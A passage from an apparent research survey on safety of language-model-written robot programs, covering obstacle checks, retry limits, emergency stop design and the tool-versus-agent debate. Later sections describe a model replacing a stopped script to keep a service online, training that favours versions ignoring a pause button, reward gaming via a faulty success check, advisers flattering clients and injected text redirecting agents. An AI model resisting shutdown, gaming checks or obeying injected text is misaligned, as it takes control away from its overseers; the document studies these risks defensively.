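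The table shows results on a real robot arm with some of the relevant information missing, except in the last row, where NeSyRo received all the information at the start. CodeSift uses language models to review the code without running it.

| System | Success | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 10.6% | 53 |
| Code as Policies with CodeSift | 10.6% | 29 |
| NeSyRo | 57.5% | 7 |
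| NeSyRo, full information | 68.8% | 6 |

Reviewing the code nearly halved the number of irreversible actions but did not raise the success rate, because a review can't supply a missing observation. Even with full information, NeSyRo succeeded only 20% of the time on tasks that required pressing a light switch, because the arm could not press accurately enough.

These programs came from GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards. With the stronger o3, Code as Policies reached 45% on long simulated tasks and NeSyRo reached 75%, so NeSyRo's checks still helped. *SAGE* (2026) found less benefit for better planners. Its precondition check blocked 206 invalid actions across four models, but clearly improved results only for the planner with no other structure to guide it.

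NeSyRo depends on people to define each skill's preconditions and effects. It also probes the environment only before the main program starts, so if someone locks a drawer after the probe, the program may act on outdated information.

### Limits on movement

A model's refusals are an unreliable safeguard. Li and colleagues report that seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when asked in text, but only 25% when they had to write a robot program. A software sandbox isn't enough either, because a program can stay within its computer permissions and still drive a robot arm into someone.

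In SafeHarness, segmentation software draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the model proposes a route for the arm as a series of points. Before the arm moves, separate code rejects the route if the gripper, or an object in it, would enter the obstacle's box. During the movement, the system halts and requests a new route if the arm gets closer to the obstacle than planned or becomes stuck.

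The route ends just above the target, so a different rule covers the final descent. If the obstacle is next to the target, the gripper approaches from the side farthest from the obstacle or turns to fit alongside it.

The SafeHarness agent, using GPT-6 Astra, was tested on 32 simulated tasks with ten episodes each. It completed the task in 81.2% of episodes and left the obstacle in place in 91.9%, so at least 73% of episodes were both successful and free of collisions. Without these checks, the same agent completed the task in 50.0% of episodes and left the obstacle in place in 34.4%.

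The obstacle still moved by more than a millimetre in about 26 of the 320 episodes. Xu and colleagues call the guarantee "limited" because the route check tests for one kind of contact in a scene that is measured approximately. If the box is 2 cm out of place, a route can pass the check and still hit the obstacle.

Simpler limits are easier to enforce. Li and colleagues' DroneServer rejects any command that would take a drone outside a permitted zone. In 110 simulated trials designed to make the drone leave the zone, the model declined 48 commands and the server blocked the other 62. Reporting both numbers is useful because the perfect combined result reveals little about how safe the model was by itself.

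In Code-as-Monitor, a language model writes the monitoring code, so a mistake about the task can end up in both the plan and the monitor. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) instead builds a monitor for people and robots working together and gives a computer-checked proof that it never allows an unsafe action to continue. The proof covers the monitor's decisions, which still depend on a correct assessment of the risk. The system has not yet run on a physical robot.

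### When another try becomes dangerous

Retrying is one of the main advantages of a program with feedback, and in simulation its only drawback is the time it takes. On the hardest group of tasks in one benchmark, the agent that Tsui and colleagues tested averaged 25.6 attempts per task. They warn that this persistence becomes hazardous around people or fragile objects. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of hurting someone, the chance over 25 attempts is 22%.

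Repeated failure is also a sign that the next attempt will fail. Suppose that a grasp works 70% of the time in nine scenes out of ten, but never works in the tenth because the position estimate is wrong. After three misses, the probability that the robot is in a hopeless scene is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^3} \approx 0.80.$$

The fourth try therefore has about a 14% chance of working, compared with 63% for the first, while the danger of each try stays the same or grows. By then the robot should take a new measurement, change its method or ask for help.

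The harness has to count attempts across runs, because a program that stops after three attempts can still lead to thirty if the model runs it ten times. The system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) has a failure budget that halts the whole loop, and *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes another system that limits retries for the same reason. Tsui and colleagues recommend an independent supervisor that also limits force, speed and the robot's working area.

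Some loops, such as the red-block loop from Code as Policies, have no limit and may never end. StarCoder's programs for RoboEval often timed out in loops. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish. A reviewer can avoid the problem by accepting only loops with a fixed maximum number of passes and requiring a time limit on every call that waits for an event.

### Stopping a program

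A robot may keep moving after the model's reply is cancelled, because the program can keep running without the model. In PyRUA-Lean, for example, blocks could keep running after they timed out. The robot may also keep moving after the program stops if the motor controller is still following its last velocity command.

A stop procedure therefore has to begin close to the motors:

```
def stop():
    controller.ignore(program)      # no further commands get through
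    controller.run(safe_action)     # for example, set the cup upright and hold still
    program.kill()
    queue.clear()                   # discard code waiting to run
    model.cancel()
```

For a software agent's standing script, the counterpart of the first line is to revoke the passwords or access keys that the script uses.

A watchdog can start this procedure automatically if the program's regular messages stop arriving. It detects a crashed program, but a program stuck in a loop may keep sending messages, so the time limit has to run separately.

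The procedure also has to be fast. A robot moving at speed $v$, with a delay $d$ before it brakes and a deceleration $b$, travels

$$v\,d + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

before it stops. At 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, that is 15 cm. If the stop had to wait ten seconds for a model's reply, the robot would travel about 5 metres.

The safe action depends on the robot. An arm can often hold still, but a drone that cuts its motors falls. An older design called Simplex pairs a capable but less thoroughly verified controller with a trusted one that can override it. *SOTER* (2018) applied this idea to robots, including a real drone, and added a safe way to hand control back to the more capable controller. SafeGate's monitor, by contrast, rejects every action after a halt, so the planner can't override the stop by trying something else.

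*RegenHarness* (2026) puts emergency stops, force limits and watchdogs in a layer below the model, outside its control. A planner can add restrictions but can't remove those set by a lower layer, and if safety-critical information is missing, the action doesn't run. According to *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), safety standards for industrial and service robots require an emergency stop and a way for a person to take over. The stop button should work even if the computer running the program has frozen.

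## Judging whether a running program pursues a goal

Some people argue that an AI system is safer if it only produces plans for others to carry out, because such a system is not an agent. A language model that writes robot programs seems to fit this description, since its output is text and the robot moves only when someone runs the program.

### The case for AI that only plans

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

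In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then explains the calculation to a user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software and leave out the action. Even an AI far more intelligent than people would then be much safer, because its instructions would give it no reason to trick the user.

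In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a bounded task. For example, a design service would generate designs, simulate them and explain the best ones, and people would decide what to build. No component would have the task of improving itself or optimising the state of the world.

Drexler accepted that the line between a system that advises and one that acts "can blur", since advice changes the world through the people who follow it. The remedy was to change what developers optimise the advice for. Let $p$ be the probability that a client follows the advice, $V$ the value of the outcome if they do, and $V_0$ the value if they don't. An adviser optimised for results maximises

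$$pV + (1-p)V_0,$$

so it can gain by raising $p$, perhaps by exaggerating the benefits. An adviser optimised for results on the condition that the client accepts maximises $V$ alone. Manipulating the client then gains it nothing.

### When the plan is a program

A route is easy to approve because a person still does the driving. With a closed-loop program, as the first section noted, a person can approve only the rule that generates the commands, not each command. The model that wrote the program produced only text, but running that text starts a system that senses and acts without further human approval. Even a conditional plan selects a branch without a person choosing it.

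Karnofsky also observed in the post that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops. In tool mode, the user provides the feedback by looking at the result and asking for a new plan. This is fast enough for choosing a route but not for catching a slipping block, so the feedback loop has to be part of the program.

Drexler allowed for this by expecting AI to take over fast tactical decisions, such as controlling vehicles, while people kept the strategic ones. Drexler's example of planning slowly for fast responses was US nuclear strategy, which people have revised over decades but which provides for an immediate counterstrike. However, planners can deliberate only about situations they foresee, and there may be no time to reconsider a planned response once events trigger it.

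*Tools versus agents*, an early discussion of Karnofsky's distinction, describes an AI that has to prevent human suffering and proposes either killing everyone or curing all diseases. Anyone can tell which of those plans to reject, but a dangerous control program may differ from a good one by a single minus sign, which is easy to miss.

People also tend to remove themselves from the process. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described writing scripts to answer a question, then letting the reliable ones act on the results with as little human input as possible.

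### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose a different price if it learned that customers responded differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't one, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

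Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left gives 0.30. If the ice gets worse and $p$ falls to 0.25, these chances swap. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials will start choosing left, and this change in its rule makes it an agent. A slip in one trial gives the mouse no reason to change its rule.

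The test can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which would show that its position was only a means to getting the cheese.

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Similarly, they classify the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

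The same test distinguishes Drexler's two advisers. If clients became easier to persuade with flattery, the adviser optimised for results would start to flatter them, while the other adviser would have no reason to change. An AI that only gives advice can therefore still be an agent in its dealings with the people who read it.

### Four cases

For the robot that puts a block in a bowl, the equivalent of rewiring the heater is reversing its sideways axis, so that every command to move left moves the hand right.

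A fixed list of moves does not change when the object is moved. The robot's hand goes to the wrong place, closes without grasping anything and continues with the next move. The list is not an agent, and it contains no statement of the goal, which exists only in the instructions or intentions of whoever wrote it.

A frozen closed-loop program sends different commands as its readings change, but it follows the same rule. Suppose each command is meant to move the hand half the remaining distance to the block. Normally the distance falls from 10 cm to 5 and then 2.5, but with the axis reversed it grows to 15 and then 22.5. The feedback that would correct for a moved block now drives the hand away from the block. Like the thermostat, the program is not an agent. Its goal appears only in its checks, such as whether the gripper is holding the block and whether the hand is above the bowl.

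A small addition complicates this verdict:

```
# at the start of each episode: h = {"error": infinity, "sign": 1}
def P(error, h):
    if abs(error) > abs(h["error"]):     # further away than before
        h["sign"] = -h["sign"]           # try the opposite direction
    h["error"] = error
    return h["sign"] * 0.5 * error, h
```

With the axis reversed, the distance grows from 10 cm to 15 cm, the program flips the sign, and the distance then falls to 7.5 cm. The code hasn't changed, but it now turns a position into a different command. Xie and colleagues' program for pushing a T-shaped block similarly updated its friction estimate after each push. Programs like these pass the test for the one kind of change their writer anticipated.

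*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines agency as the authority to change the controller while it runs, including its parameters, strategy or objectives. Under that definition, the sign-flipping program has a small amount of agency, while the original program has none, even if it runs for a long time without help.

The verdict also changes if the process that develops the program counts as part of the system. If the axis is reversed in every practice run, the first version fails, the model examines the record and changes the sign, and the acceptance test keeps the new version. Kumar's system corrected a similar sign error in its camera code. The controllers from Hu and colleagues run without any model, but the coding agents that developed them could adapt in this way.

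Here the acceptance test defines the goal, which may differ from what people want. For example, a faulty simulator might report success whenever the gripper opens, wherever the block is. If the process then favours programs that only open the gripper, its goal is to get the success report, and getting the block into the bowl was only a means to that.

By the same reasoning, a fixed list of coordinates and the model that wrote it can together be an agent, because the model would write different coordinates if told that the axis was reversed. Freezing a program therefore leaves the adaptive part of the system in place, but that part can adapt only before the run.

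In the fourth case, the model revises the code during the run, as in the experiment by Naouali and colleagues, so it could correct the sign within the same episode. A model can pass this test, but not reliably, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded in half of the scenes in the reversed-coordinates experiment described earlier when it chose each movement itself.

When a language model keeps running as the robot acts, its goal is in its context, along with images and printed output. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that such agents interpret outside content with the same mechanism they use for instructions, so text in an email or on a web page can redirect them. A note left on the robot's table might do the same. A frozen program that only detects blocks and bowls would process the note's pixels without reading the text.

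| System | After the axis is reversed | Is it an agent? | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of moves | Same commands, wrong place | No | With the writer |
| Frozen closed-loop program | The hand moves further away | No, unless its code adapts to this change | Checks in the code |
| Program and its development process | A corrected version follows failed trials | Yes | Acceptance test |
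| Model revising code during the run | It may correct the sign in the same episode | Yes, if it can adapt | The model's context |

### A thermostat or something more persistent

These verdicts support treating a frozen controller like a thermostat, which only reacts to a few readings. Foster distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. A Kubernetes operator, for example, is software that compares the state of a group of computers with the desired state and applies known fixes. It acts on its own but is not an agent in Foster's sense, because a developer fixed its policy beforehand. People can inspect and test a fixed policy before using it, but when the policy is generated during the run, they can only test the generating system in advance.

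*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the thermostat. The thermostat senses the effects of its own switching, but no outcome changes how it behaves next time.

The program with the reversed axis kept making the same mistake and did not search for another method, which shows how narrow a frozen program can be. The claim that people can inspect such a program is weaker, because of the untested paths and unreadable neural policies described in the previous section.

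The opposing view is that feedback, memory and retries already make a program persistent, and that persistence is much of what makes agents hard to correct. Older definitions support this view, including the one from cybernetics (the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication), which Kenton and colleagues summarise as behaviour that adapts to achieve an objective. The block program meets that definition without changing its rule, because it picks the block up again if someone takes it out of the gripper and puts it back on the table.

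This persistence can interfere with human decisions. If an operator shuts down the web shop for maintenance, the script that checks its health every minute will restart it, because its code does not distinguish a crash from a deliberate shutdown. The operator has to stop the script as well, which is easy once they know it exists, because it has no code to detect or prevent attempts to stop it.

Another reason agents can be hard to shut down, according to Foster, is that stopping them may destroy learned strategies and unfinished plans. This hardly applies to the block program, whose memory resets every episode, so stopping it loses at most one run. Stopping a model that has spent hours learning about a robot loses more, unless the harness saves its notes.

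The concern about persistence is stronger for the development process. Kenton and colleagues find that an agent whose decisions a person can override generally does worse if it chooses its policy without accounting for how those overrides work. Something similar could happen during practice runs if people sometimes press pause and the acceptance test counts every interrupted run as a failure. A version that ignores the pause button would then score higher and be kept.

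The resulting program could be hard to correct even if it is not an agent. Developers could leave interrupted runs out of the score, but if people interrupt mainly when something is going wrong, this would make bad versions look better than they are. It is safer to put the stop control where neither the program nor its developer can change it.

If the model is still available during the run, it can also respond to the shutdown. A model instructed to keep the web shop online might treat the stopped script as a fault and write a new one. It is therefore reasonable to compare a frozen program to a thermostat only when no model can replace the program.

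### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead score how well a proposed goal predicts a system's choices. For a single decision $D$ made after observing $s$, the score is

$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s)\big] - \log\frac{1}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, and $\pi_\beta$ predicts the choices of a system that pursues the goal, with $\beta$ setting its level of skill. The second term is the score for guessing at random. If a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, the score is $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score is zero if the system's actions can't affect the goal.

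Suppose a block is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A frozen program that always moves towards the block scores 0.69, while a fixed list of moves that always goes left scores zero, because the goal predicts its moves no better than chance. But if the block is always on the left, the list also scores 0.69. The measure can distinguish the program from the list only if the tester varies the block's position.

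The frozen program can therefore get the highest possible score, 0.69, even though it fails Kenton and colleagues' test. The goal predicts its behaviour perfectly, but the program's rule would not adapt to a reversed axis. After the reversal, it would move away from the block every time and score 0.69 again, because consistently achieving the opposite of a goal earns the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

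Measuring goals is harder when the system is a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the open model GPT-OSS-20B moved through small grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responded to the task rather than to a familiar layout. But it made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, so a poor score can mean that a system lacks skill rather than a goal.

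Some grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Someone who saw only those moves might conclude that it was trying to collect keys.

Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activations, from which they recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. For a generated program, reading the code can partly replace this analysis. A reader would see a branch that collects a useless key, unless the choice was made inside a neural network that the program calls.

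Researchers disagree about how much such measures can establish. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) recommends developing them for safety evaluations of potentially dangerous models, but describes its own work as preliminary. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measurement is possible. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), whether even a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary and what goal they attribute to it.

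Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the observer includes. For a robot program, a practical test for including a language model is whether the model can still edit or replace the program. While it can, a safety assessment should treat the two as one system. Once the model loses that access, the program can be assessed alone, provided nobody restores the access without a new assessment.
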